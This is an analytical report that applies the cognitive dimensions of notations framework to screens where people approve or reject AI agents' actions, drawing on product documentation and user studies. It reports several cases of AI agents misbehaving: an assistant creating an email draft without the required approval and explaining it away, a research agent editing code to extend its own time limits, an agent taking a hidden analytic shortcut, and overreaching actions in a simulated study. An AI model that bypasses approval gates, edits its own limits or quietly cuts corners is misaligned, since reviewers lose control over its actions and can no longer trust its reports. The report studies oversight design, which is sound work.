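# Cognitive dimensions of notations applied to screens where people approve or reject AI agents' actions

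## What are the cognitive dimensions of notations?

The cognitive dimensions of notations are a set of terms for describing how the structure of a notation helps or hinders the people who use it. A notation is any system of marks or actions through which someone reads and changes information, such as a programming language, sheet music, a spreadsheet or a telephone keypad. Thomas Green, then at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, proposed the first of the terms in *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (1989). Over the next decade or so, he, Alan Blackwell, Marian Petre and others developed them into a framework, which was first used mostly in the design of programming languages. In principle, the framework applies to anything that stores and displays information, including screens where people approve or reject an AI agent's actions.

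An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions in software. Each action, such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file, is a tool call. Many agents stop before a risky tool call and wait for a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stop as a blocking gate, where the user has to approve, reject or modify the action before the agent can continue. The interface at the gate is an approval screen, and the person who decides there is the reviewer. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval of single operations in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. No published study appears to have applied the cognitive dimensions to these screens.

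### Dictating Pascal

In the 1980s a team built a system that let people write Pascal programs by speaking. It was for people who could not easily write or type, for example because of severe arthritis. According to Green, the speech recognition worked reasonably well, and dictating existing Pascal code gave acceptable results. The project still failed, because hardly anyone can compose a Pascal program aloud.

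The recogniser relied on Pascal's strict grammar to narrow down what the speaker might have said, so the program had to be grammatically correct at every moment. In practice, the speaker had to dictate it from the first line to the last. Programmers don't work in that order. Green borrows an example from a study of how experts write a program that computes an average. The expert starts with the most important line, which prints the answer. That line needs a calculation, the calculation needs a count and a sum, those need some numbers, and reading the numbers needs a loop. The finished text runs in more or less the reverse order. A programmer with pencil and paper can write the last line first and fill in the space above it, but one using the dictation machine had to work out everything in their head before speaking, or guess.

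Blackwell and Green (2002), in *Notational Systems*, attribute the failure to a combination of three things. The users were designing, and people who design keep changing their minds. The language had many internal dependencies, so a line in one place required something in another. The machine also restricted the order of work. All three were needed to cause the trouble. Dictating a finished program went well on the same machine because nobody was designing anything, and programmers writing Pascal on paper could start wherever they liked.

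Research on human–computer interaction had no vocabulary for this kind of fault, a poor fit between the structure of information, the tools for handling it and the type of work people were doing. The cognitive dimensions supplied that vocabulary. Premature commitment is a constraint on order that makes users decide before they have the information they need. Viscosity is resistance to change. The dictation machine was also very viscous, because its editing commands, too, required the program to be grammatical at every step.

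### What a system consists of, and what people do with it

Green's slogan for the lesson was "System = Notation + Environment". Blackwell and Green later extended it to four components.

The notation is what the user sees and edits, such as letters, musical notes or the shapes in a drawing program. On a device with buttons, the user's actions are the notation, so pressing digits on a telephone counts as writing a number. The editing environment supplies the operations for changing the marks. A word-processed letter and a handwritten one share a notation but differ in environment, which is why only the first is easy to correct. The medium determines whether the marks last and whether the user can reach them in any order. A spoken telephone menu is tiresome because each option is gone by the time the next arrives, a problem the same menu on paper wouldn't have.

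Sub-devices, the fourth component, are parts of a system that have their own notation. A helper device offers another view of the material, such as the outline view in a word processor. Sticky notes on the edge of a monitor are also helper devices, and Blackwell and Green want any analysis to include them. A redefinition device changes the main notation, as a macro recorder does when it turns several commands into one. Each sub-device needs a separate analysis because it may be clumsy even if the main system is not.

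The dictation machine coped with dictating finished code and failed at composing, so a verdict on it has to specify the use. Blackwell and Green distinguish six generic uses, which they call activities:

- Incrementation: adding to a structure without reorganising it, like putting a new card in a card file.
- Transcription: copying from one form into another, like taking down a book's details on an index card.
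- Modification: changing a structure that already exists, like rearranging a spreadsheet.
- Exploratory design: making something whose final form the maker cannot foresee, like a sketch.
- Searching: hunting for a known target, like a name in a telephone book.
- Exploratory understanding: working out how something is organised, like the basis of a classification.

The last two activities were added later. *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998), a tutorial for designers, listed only the four that involve building or changing something. According to *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (Blackwell, Britton and colleagues, 2001), a questionnaire for users then added searching, and a workshop in December 2000 took up exploratory understanding.

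Each activity needs a particular set of values on the dimensions, called its activity profile, so a dimension can be judged good or bad only for a given activity. Viscosity does a lot of harm to someone sketching a new product, but none to someone copying out an address list, who has nothing to change. Green and Blackwell suggest that a safety-critical system may be better off with high viscosity, because a small slip can do great damage where changes are easy.

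A spreadsheet formula names the cells it uses, but a cell doesn't show which other cells use it. Such an unseen link is called a hidden dependency. Hidden dependencies slow people down. Green cites a study in which experienced users spent 42 per cent of their time moving the cursor, mainly to inspect other cells. According to the tutorial, spreadsheets are still enormously popular because people often use them to get ideas down fast, and one-way links are quicker to make and change than links that show at both ends.

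The published profiles disagree in places and leave out some activities. Green and Blackwell mark premature commitment as harmful to all four of their activities, but four years later Blackwell and Green say it is not a problem in transcription, because a copyist creates nothing new. The tutorial's table of profiles has no columns for searching or exploratory understanding. Blackwell and colleagues say little more about searching and reading to understand than that these activities demand the least. The framework therefore offers less ready-made guidance for people who mainly read and judge than for people who build.

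### The dimensions

Fifteen terms cover the core lists, if juxtaposability, which Green and Blackwell treat together with visibility, counts as a dimension of its own.

| Dimension | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Resistance to change | Switching a long document from US to UK spelling by hand |
| Visibility | How easily the user can bring a part into view | A fax machine that takes a dozen button presses to display its stored call-back number |
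| Juxtaposability | Ability to compare items side by side | A digital alarm clock that displays the current time or the alarm time, never both |
| Premature commitment | An order of work that forces decisions before the information is there | Having to pick up cutlery before choosing the food |
| Hidden dependencies | Important links that the notation does not show | A web page whose owner cannot see which other pages link to it |
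| Role-expressiveness | How readily a reader can infer what a part is for | A circuit diagram in which an engineer quickly spots the amplifier |
| Error-proneness | How far the notation invites mistakes | The letters I and O, which look like one and zero |
| Abstraction | User-defined shortcuts that stand for many items or steps | A quick-dial code on a telephone |
| Secondary notation | Extra information outside the official syntax | Big letters for an important date in a paper diary |
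| Closeness of mapping | How closely the notation resembles what it describes | A distant case: an early word processor that gave a character count only after saving the file |
| Consistency | Similar meanings in similar forms | Car-radio menus in which the same key always means "back" |
| Diffuseness | Wordiness, or greed for space | Big icons that crowd a small display |
| Hard mental operations | Heavy demands on memory or reasoning | Threading a maze while remembering every untried branch |
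| Provisionality | How far a user can make a tentative mark without being bound by it | An architect's faint pencil line |
| Progressive evaluation | Ability to check unfinished work at any time | A spreadsheet that recalculates after each entry |

The list of dimensions has no fixed length. Green discussed five in 1989 and briefly named a few more. Green and Petre had 13 by 1996. Blackwell and Green give the total as 13 but define 14. *Affordances of Sketched Notations for Multimodal UI Design and Development Tools* (2025), which applies the dimensions to software that turns sketches into user interfaces, also uses 14. Blackwell and colleagues discuss ten more candidates, including "useful awkwardness", which describes interfaces whose clumsiness makes people stop and think. Green had expected additions like these. He compared the dimensions to what biologists know about plant growth. A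 good deal follows from knowing that plants need nitrogen, phosphates and sunlight, but biologists may always find another trace substance that plants need.

Most of the dimensions have names that sound like faults, and Blackwell and colleagues concede that readers keep mistaking them for a list of usability problems.

Viscosity, the most familiar of the terms, has two forms. In repetition viscosity, the user has to repeat similar actions to make what they think of as one change, such as changing the spelling of a word throughout a document. In knock-on viscosity, one change makes further repairs necessary. For example, a writer who inserts a new figure has to renumber all the later ones and update every reference to them.

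For some notations, an analyst can calculate how much work a change takes. To move a piece of staff music into another key, a copyist has to rewrite the key signature and all *n* notes, so the work grows in proportion to *n*, written *O*(*n*), and *n* can be in the thousands. In tonic sol-fa, which names notes by their place in the scale, the same change takes a single action.

Blackwell and Green describe a test in which Green and Petre timed an experienced user editing three versions of a short program that computes a rocket's flight path. The user added a correction for air resistance, working from a print-out of the change so that the times would reflect editing rather than thinking. The edit took 63.3 seconds in Basic, an ordinary text language, 193.6 seconds in Prograph and 508.3 seconds in LabVIEW. Prograph and LabVIEW are visual languages, in which the programmer draws boxes and joins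 them with wires. In LabVIEW, the user had to move the old boxes and rebuild many of the wires to fit the new material. The authors call this a "straw test", which is fair for a single small edit, but an eightfold gap is hard to dismiss. Wires also have an advantage, because they show where each piece of data goes, while in Basic a value set on one page may be used many pages later with nothing to mark the link.

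### The five-step method

Blackwell and Green set out a procedure for applying the vocabulary to a design:

1. Get to know the system.
2. Decide which activities the user will engage in.
3. Pick a few representative tasks.
4. Go through each task step by step with the dimensions in hand. Can the user start anywhere? How would they put a mistake right, or act on second thoughts? Which abstractions are in play? The answers make up the observed profile.
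5. Compare the observed profile with the ideal one for the activity.

Blackwell and Green's example of a central-heating controller fits these steps. The device has a separate programme for each day of the week, with three heating periods a day, each with an on time and an off time. Suppose a household wants the same hours from Monday to Friday and changes them now and then, so the activity is modification. The household must make thirty entries for what it thinks of as six. This is repetition viscosity, which is harmful for modification. One commercial controller has a Copy function that repeats a day's settings on the following day. This removes part of the viscosity, but Blackwell and Green report that this one extra function made the device much harder to explain, and users could not readily check what Copy had done.

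### Every improvement has a price

Copy is a small abstraction, and abstraction is the standard remedy for viscosity. The framework calls such a remedy a design manoeuvre, a change meant to improve one dimension, usually while making another worse. Word-processor styles illustrate these trade-offs better than a heating controller can.

Blackwell and Green reprint a newsgroup exchange in which a user of FrameMaker, a program for laying out long documents, complains angrily about having to copy formats by hand into all the files of a book after every change. Another participant replies that the program has a command for copying formats, which doesn't address the complaint. Blackwell and Green suggest that if the two had shared the vocabulary, the first could have said that FrameMaker was too viscous for modifying a book and needed a higher level of abstraction, such as a tree of styles. With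 a style called Heading, a writer can change one definition instead of what might be forty separate headings. Styles can also inherit from one another, so if Subheading takes its font from Heading, changing the font in Heading updates both.

A third participant pointed out that changing a parent style can cause unwelcome surprises among its children, and the writer may have no way of knowing in advance which styles those are. In Microsoft Word 5.1, the dialog box for modifying a style showed its parent but not its children. Green had described the same gap in an earlier version, where the user had to search through all the other styles to find out which ones depended on a given style. The manoeuvre that lowered the viscosity has therefore added hidden dependencies.

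To benefit from styles, the writer also has to plan ahead and choose them before it is clear which distinctions the document needs. Suppose a writer gives warnings and tips the same style and later wants the warnings in red. Someone then has to go through the whole text and separate the two by hand, which brings back the viscosity. Green and Blackwell warn that people often choose abstractions almost by guesswork and may not find the choice easy to undo. Any program that lets users define styles also needs a place to define and edit them, which is another sub-device to learn, with its own dimensions.

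A designer could then make the hidden dependencies visible, for example with a command that highlights everything a given style affects. Spreadsheets now have such commands for their cells, but Green and Blackwell point out a drawback, which is that the dependencies of two different cells are hard to compare. Whether styles are worth the trade-offs again depends on the activity. They surely are for a manual that several people will revise for years, but probably not for a two-page letter.

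Green and Blackwell use an analogy from physics to explain why improvements tend to involve trade-offs. Heating a fixed quantity of gas in a rigid container raises its pressure while its volume stays the same. Heating it under a piston that holds the pressure steady increases its volume instead. For an ideal gas, *pV*/*T* stays constant, so choosing two of the three quantities (pressure, volume and temperature), within reason, determines the third. Green and Blackwell call this pairwise independence and think that many of the cognitive dimensions behave in the same way. A designer can lower viscosity without changing visibility, provided that something else, perhaps hidden dependencies, can change.

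The comparison is loose, because no equation connects viscosity to hidden dependencies the way one connects pressure to volume. Blackwell and colleagues call these notions intuitive rather than exact. Blackwell and Green acknowledge that the idea has given some readers difficulty and that no proper analysis of the trade-offs existed when they wrote. The analogy gives a designer good reason to look for what an improvement makes worse, but the designer cannot use it to predict how much worse.

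### What the authors claim for it

Blackwell and Green make mostly modest claims for the dimensions, which they present as discussion tools that name things experienced designers already half know but have trouble explaining to one another. They want a "broad-brush" evaluation that a non-specialist can carry out quickly, even on a design that exists only as an idea. This makes the framework less precise than rival methods, some of which predict how many seconds a task will take. In their own comparison, Green and Blackwell label cognitive dimensions "vague" and the rivals "precise metric". Most researchers have used the framework for discussion, as intended. Hadhrawi, Blackwell and Church (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Cognitive Dimensions*, counted 585 publications that used it to discuss a design and 211 that used it to evaluate one.

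Blackwell and Green hold that the framework describes "necessary (though not sufficient)" conditions for usability. On this view, a system whose profile clashes with the user's activity will cause trouble, whatever its other merits. A system whose profile fits may still be bad, because the dimensions cover only the structure of information and the means of handling it. They exclude button size, appearance and the feelings a system arouses. They also exclude the context of use, which Green and Blackwell consider important but leave to other methods.

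## What kind of notation is an approval screen?

Blackwell and Green's method begins with getting to know the system. For an approval screen, that means starting with what happens before anything appears on it, because software approves or rejects many tool calls without involving a person.

### From tool call to answer

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the route in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. When the model requests a tool call, the software checks it in up to six steps:

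1. Hooks, which are scripts that a developer adds. A hook can block the call outright, but its approval does not override deny rules or ask rules.
2. Deny rules. If one matches, the software blocks the call.
3. Ask rules. If one matches, the call normally goes straight to the person.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session. One mode approves file edits inside the working folder, for instance, and another approves nearly everything.
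5. Allow rules. If one matches, the call runs.
6. The person. If no earlier step has settled the matter, the software passes the call to a function that can put it on a screen.

Deny, ask and allow rules are standing rules, meaning permissions someone sets in advance for a whole class of actions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a simpler gate that sends the person any action that the deny and allow rules don't cover. They suggest sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

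The order of the checks is part of the grammar, and it can change what gets approved even when two products use the same three kinds of rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks ask rules before allow rules. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers that company's agent software, gives the opposite order. Suppose a developer allows all commands of the version-control program git but adds a rule to ask before "git push", which sends work to a shared server. Under these orders, Claude Code will ask before pushing, while Docker's agent will push without asking.

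LangChain's *Human in the loop*, part of the documentation for another agent toolkit, explains how an agent pauses for approval. When a call needs a decision, the software saves the agent's state and stops the agent until somebody answers. The software then runs the call, or writes the model a message about the refusal, and the agent continues from where it stopped. If the model has requested several risky calls at once, the software by default lists them all in a single request that needs a separate answer for each.

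### The design space

Wang and colleagues classified the approval features of products, research prototypes and plugins by six design choices, which are unrelated to the cognitive dimensions.

| Design choice | Question | Values found |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What does the person approve? | A single command, a batch, a plan, a file change, or an extension of the agent's permissions |
| Granularity | How much does one answer cover? | One command, one tool call, one plan or checkpoint, a session, or an amount that varies with risk |
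| Trigger | When does the agent stop? | At every action, at the edge of a sandbox, above a risk threshold, on a dangerous pattern, where a user's rule requires it, or when the agent's confidence is low |
| Response options | What can the person answer? | Allow or deny; the same with memory; approve, edit or reject; several tiers; approval with comments |
| Measures against fatigue | How does the product cut down on requests? | "Always allow", a sandbox, risk screening, approval of whole plans, approval for a session, or no approvals at all |
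| Information | What does the screen show? | A bare question, the raw command, the command with an explanation of its risk, a diff, an outline plan, or a summary that expands |

A sandbox is a closed-off area that limits which files and connections the agent can access. A diff shows exactly what an edit would add and remove.

The barest screens are those of ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, and of Manus, a general-purpose agent, in its default settings. Both let the user allow or deny an action, with almost no context. Most products also let one answer apply for the rest of the session or permanently. LangChain's toolkit lets the reviewer change the details of a call before approving it. Administrators of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have four tiers: allow an action, warn about it, require a further check, or deny it. Devin, an agent that writes software,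 submits a plan for approval and later the finished code. Users can comment on the plan.

Wang and colleagues noticed that reviewers get the most informative displays, diffs and plans, when approving file edits and plans, but that for the most common request, a single command, they usually get one line of raw text.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows an approval prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and four options. Two are a plain yes and a plain no. The other two approve the command and also affect later actions. One saves a standing rule for "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for anything that might follow "npm test". The other turns on auto mode, in which a model called a classifier reviews later actions in the user's place.

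The survey relies on public documents as of April 2026, and its categories already seem too simple. It classifies Claude Code as allow or deny with memory, but according to the newer documentation, reviewers can also attach a comment to a yes or a no. LangChain has added a fourth response, for when the agent has asked the person a question.

Wang and colleagues also report that no product had adopted risk-adaptive screening, in which an action's estimated risk determines whether the person sees it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users can send approval requests to a second AI agent, which lets low-risk and medium-risk actions through if the policy allows them and refuses critical ones. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the main one is under pressure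 to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle to finishing its task. In Codex, however, risk determines whether an action runs, and the person may not see the request whether it is approved or refused.

### What a setting does in practice

The options on an approval screen are just the part of a permission system that the user sees. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides such systems into three stages. In specification, the user expresses a wish, perhaps by picking "Always allow" from a list or by writing a sentence. In derivation, the software turns that wish into an internal rule, either by a fixed procedure or by having an AI model interpret it. In enforcement, ordinary code, an AI model or the user may check the agent's actions against the rule.

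They applied this scheme to 21 proposals, nearly all from research papers, and to five commercial agents. Six proposals accept permissions in ordinary language, and five predict a policy from the task without user input. Only three proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. Four of the five commercial agents do this at least some of the time, and the same four have the user choose from a fixed list of settings. Approval screens therefore come mainly from industry, and researchers have worked mostly on systems that need them less.

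Michael and Roesner also tested whether the settings did what their labels promised. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's controls differed between modes. In chat mode, it required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, it had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Five agents from two companies are a small sample of fast-changing products, but a few reproducible cases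 are enough to show that a label can be a poor guide to what the software does.

A reviewer's answer can also have no effect. LangChain lets developers add a test that selects which calls need human review, and the software repeats the test when the agent resumes. If the test no longer selects the call, the software runs it and ignores the reviewer's answer, even if it was a rejection. LangChain warns developers to make sure the test gives the same result both times.

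### Three notations on one screen

In a constructed example, someone asks an agent to tidy a team's shared folder. After working for a while, the agent asks to delete 214 old files. The buttons on the approval screen read "Allow once", "Always allow in this folder" and "Deny".

The request is realistic, as Michael and Roesner reproduce one from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, for permission to delete files in its working folder. Whether such a screen appears depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before running a command that finds and deletes files. Codex in its Auto preset runs commands in the working folder without requesting approval, so it might do the same cleanup without showing a screen.

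In Blackwell and Green's terms, the example screen has three notations and a helper device. This division is an original analysis, and no study has tested it.

The proposal is the notation the agent writes. Here it is a deletion command, with either 214 file names or a pattern that matches them. On most screens the reviewer can read the proposal but not edit it, so the editing environment offers almost no operations.

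The responses form a second notation, just as pressing digits on a telephone counts as writing a number. This notation has a vocabulary of only three, but its rules can still be surprising. In Claude Code, a comment attached to "No" reaches the model as the reason for the refusal, but one attached to "Yes" arrives only after the action has run. A reviewer who approves the deletion and adds "but keep the invoices" has therefore written the note too late. LangChain's toolkit has a response meant for answering an agent's question. The model receives its text as the result of a successful tool call, so LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. An agent that received "please don't" this way could conclude that the deletion had worked.

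Standing rules are the third notation. The "Always allow in this folder" button belongs to both the rules and the responses, because pressing it answers the request and writes a rule. In the framework, the rules are a redefinition device because they change which proposals will appear in future, and each rule is an abstraction that stands for many later answers. Like word-processor styles, rules need a place where users can manage them. Claude Code has a dialog that lists every rule and the file it comes from. Claude Code also offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The button in the example doesn't meet that standard, because the reviewer can't tell from its label whether the rule covers deleting old files, deleting any file or doing anything in the folder.

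The helper device is the trace, the displayed record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. It offers another view of the work behind the proposal, such as how the agent arrived at 214 files. The trace can be far longer than the proposal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. When asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log.

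Each part involves the reviewer in different activities:

| Part | Who writes it | Nearest activities |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent | Searching for signs of trouble; exploratory understanding of what the action would do |
| Responses | The reviewer | Incrementation, as each answer adds one decision to the session |
| Standing rules | The reviewer, a developer or an administrator | Incrementation for a new rule; modification for a revised one; exploratory design for a policy on actions nobody has seen yet |
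| Trace | The agent and its software | Searching; exploratory understanding |

### An activity missing from the list

The framework's activity types fit the proposal worst, and the proposal is the part that matters most. A reviewer judges it without adding to it, copying it or, on most screens, changing it, which rules out incrementation, transcription and modification. The agent has already done the designing, so exploratory design is ruled out too. Searching requires a known target, so a reviewer can search for familiar dangers, such as a path that leads outside the folder, but a proposal may be wrong in a way nobody thought to look for.

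Exploratory understanding is the closest match to what a reviewer does. But a reviewer has to finish with a yes or no that takes effect at once, whereas someone working out how a library arranges its books can stop at any point with a partial answer and do no harm. The reviewer is also under time pressure, even when the software sets no deadline, because the agent can't continue until they answer. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work.

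Judging involves more than exploratory understanding followed by incrementation, though a defender of the framework could reasonably describe it that way. Blackwell and Green do expect one system to involve several activities, and code reviewers and copy-editors have long read other people's work in order to pass or reject it. But a reviewer also has to compare the proposal with what the user wanted, which the user may never have written down in full. "Tidy the folder" doesn't settle whether a three-year-old contract is clutter. The reviewer must also decide how much reading is enough. Unlike someone searching, who can stop on finding the target, a reviewer stops on feeling sure enough to accept the consequences.

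The last step of the five-step method compares a system with the ideal profile for its activity. No published profile is therefore available for this step, and an analyst has to derive one from the task. For the 214 files, a sensible starting requirement would be that the reviewer can see the files, compare them with the original instruction and find out what else depends on them. Low viscosity is useful in a sketching program but less obviously good when one click deletes a team's documents.

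### Planning, monitoring and auditing

Other forms of oversight fit the six activities better. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, sort oversight by when it takes place. Steering comes before the run and includes setting limits and revising a plan with the agent. Real-time monitoring happens during the run and includes approval, which is monitoring with compulsory stops. Post-hoc auditing happens after the run.

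Planning together is close to exploratory design, because the user can still rewrite the plan before any action depends on it. Watching a live trace is mostly searching through text that keeps moving. Auditing is exploratory understanding without the time pressure, though by then files may already have been deleted. It can draw on records that a reviewer would not have during the run. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs that hold the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results. When a security alert reports unusual activity, an AI agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

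Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. They find that developers tend to give users ways to intervene but neglect to help them understand and observe the system, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

Two of their cases suggest which faults an approval screen can catch. The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, ran into time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limits. A reviewer looking at a diff could have seen the whole fault in one edit.

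The other case comes from the paper's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the numbers fell within the permitted margin. An approval screen probably would not have helped, because a reviewer would expect to approve running an analysis script and saving a table of results. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure after the run.

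## Does the screen force decisions before the reviewer can judge them?

An approval screen can cause premature commitment because the reviewer has to answer before the agent continues, even if the facts needed to decide come later. Green and Blackwell give the example of an amateur signwriter, who starts painting without knowing how wide the words will be and has to guess whether they will fit the board. A professional paints the words on another surface first, measures them and copies them onto the board. This avoids the guess but adds work, which Green and Blackwell call enforced lookahead.

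Reviewers may face the same choice between guessing and looking ahead when they approve a plan, write standing rules or answer a single request. An approval screen has the same problem as the dictation machine only if the same three conditions hold: the user is designing, the parts depend on one another, and the system restricts the order of work. Applying this test to approval screens is this report's own analysis, but three recent experiments provide evidence for it.

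### Approving a plan

Plan approval can meet all three conditions. A user who can rewrite the plan is designing it, later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones, and the user has to decide on the plan before seeing any results.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this arrangement with 248 people recruited online. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use now, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

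Three of the six plans had faults. In one task, the user wanted to make two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one. The task always failed when participants could not edit the plan, yet 80 to 89 per cent of those participants trusted the plan to work. Editing raised the success rate to between 10 and 13 per cent. Premature commitment doesn't explain this result well. A tutorial had told participants who could edit that each step could hold only one action, so they had the information to find the fault, but most still missed it.

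A trip to Japan is a better example. The plan was correct, but during the run the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, because the assistant had not yet made the choice. Participants who could check each action succeeded in 22 to 23 per cent of runs, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for those who could not. Seeing the choice before accepting it helped, but most of these runs still failed.

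On average, people's edits made the faulty currency plan slightly better but all three correct plans slightly worse. In an alarm-setting task whose original plan was correct, letting people edit lowered the success rate from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. Across all six tasks, participants who could intervene in both the planning and the run succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who could intervene in neither, which is not a reliable difference. Taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and taking part in the run made it more effortful.

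He and colleagues had expected involvement to improve people's judgement of when to trust the assistant. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. About half of all judgements met this standard, whether or not participants could edit the plan. Involvement did not improve the calibration of trust in the run's outcome either. The standard for plans is rather harsh, because one "imperfect" plan, for paying a credit-card bill, succeeded 78 per cent of the time with no help, so trusting it was reasonable. The clearest evidence that a plausible plan can mislead people is the currency plan, which never worked unedited.

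Approving a plan is premature only for faults that depend on something the agent has yet to find or choose. Reviewers can't see these faults in the plan, however carefully they read, so only a later check can catch them. Faults already in the plan call for more careful reading, and waiting would not help.

### Writing rules before any action appears

Blackwell and Green describe a prototype conferencing system in which people had to label a contribution as a query, a rebuttal or something else before they could write it. Writing a standing rule in advance is similar, because the user approves or rejects a whole class of actions before seeing any of them. All three conditions hold here too, since the user is designing a policy, a good rule depends on the actions it will cover, and the user has to write the rule before those actions come up.

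In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through one simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

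One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

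| | Approved every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the larger gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the last recruits to the rules group without randomising. The gaps were even wider among the randomised participants alone, but only 16 of them had written rules. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group.

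Early commitment explains few of the overreaching actions that ran. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 cases of overreach. "Allow" rules let 15 run, "never" rules blocked 31, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved nine in ten of the 148 actions that ran, and only the other 15 resulted from decisions made in advance. Deciding in advance also caused the opposite error, because "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

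Participants had mostly avoided committing themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, understandably, since they didn't know what would come up that day. Before writing any rules, they had all judged two example actions in each category. In 66 cases a participant gave the two examples different answers, and in 53 of those the participant then chose "ask" for the category. Green and Blackwell would call such a category an over-generalised abstraction. "Spending money" covers both the airport ride the user requested and the lounge pass nobody mentioned, so no single verdict suits both.

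For private-data actions, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have worked because both such actions that day were overreach. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule. In the framework's terms, "ask" provides provisionality. It let people put off the decision until they could see the action, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and then they usually said yes.

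They also approved 67 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 46 per cent under automated review and 40 per cent among those asked about every action. Selection could explain part of this gap, since the most cautious people had written "never" and did not see those requests. But it cannot explain the overall result, because 60 per cent of all 245 cases still ran, counting those that rules decided automatically. Yan's data cannot show why. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, although they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups.

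It is harder to say whether these were poor decisions. Yan defines overreach by the assigned task, not by harm, and at least 84 per cent of every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real users might welcome. There was also no real money or messages at stake. There is some evidence of inconsistency. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an example before the day began and later received a matching request under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of these, either because they had reconsidered or weren't paying much attention. Premature commitment can explain why so few rules settled anything, but most of the overreach ran because of decisions people made later, when they could see the action.

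### Answering one request at a time

Requiring separate approval for every action blocked the most overreach in Yan's study. This is only weak evidence that single requests don't come too early, because the actions hardly depended on one another. For example, whether to buy a lounge pass has little to do with whether to delete an old timesheet.

Suppose instead that an agent planning a trip asks to pay a non-refundable hotel deposit before it has looked up any flights. The reviewer must either imagine the rest of the trip or guess. Green and Blackwell describe the same difficulty with telephone menus, where callers must decide whether to press 1 before they have heard the other options. Listing several pending tool calls together, as LangChain's toolkit does by default, can reduce this problem, but only for calls the agent has already requested.

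In the hotel example, the parts depend on one another and the agent sets the order. The remaining condition, that the person is designing, usually isn't met, because a reviewer with a settled goal is judging the agent's work. It is met when the reviewer is still choosing dates or a budget as the requests come in. Single requests therefore resemble the dictation machine least, though a reviewer who isn't designing can still lack an important fact.

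The agent can also finish its work before asking for any review. The reviewer can then see everything, but an early mistake may have spoiled all the later work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for an option between this and checking every step. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no more popular, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, checked each step in order until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

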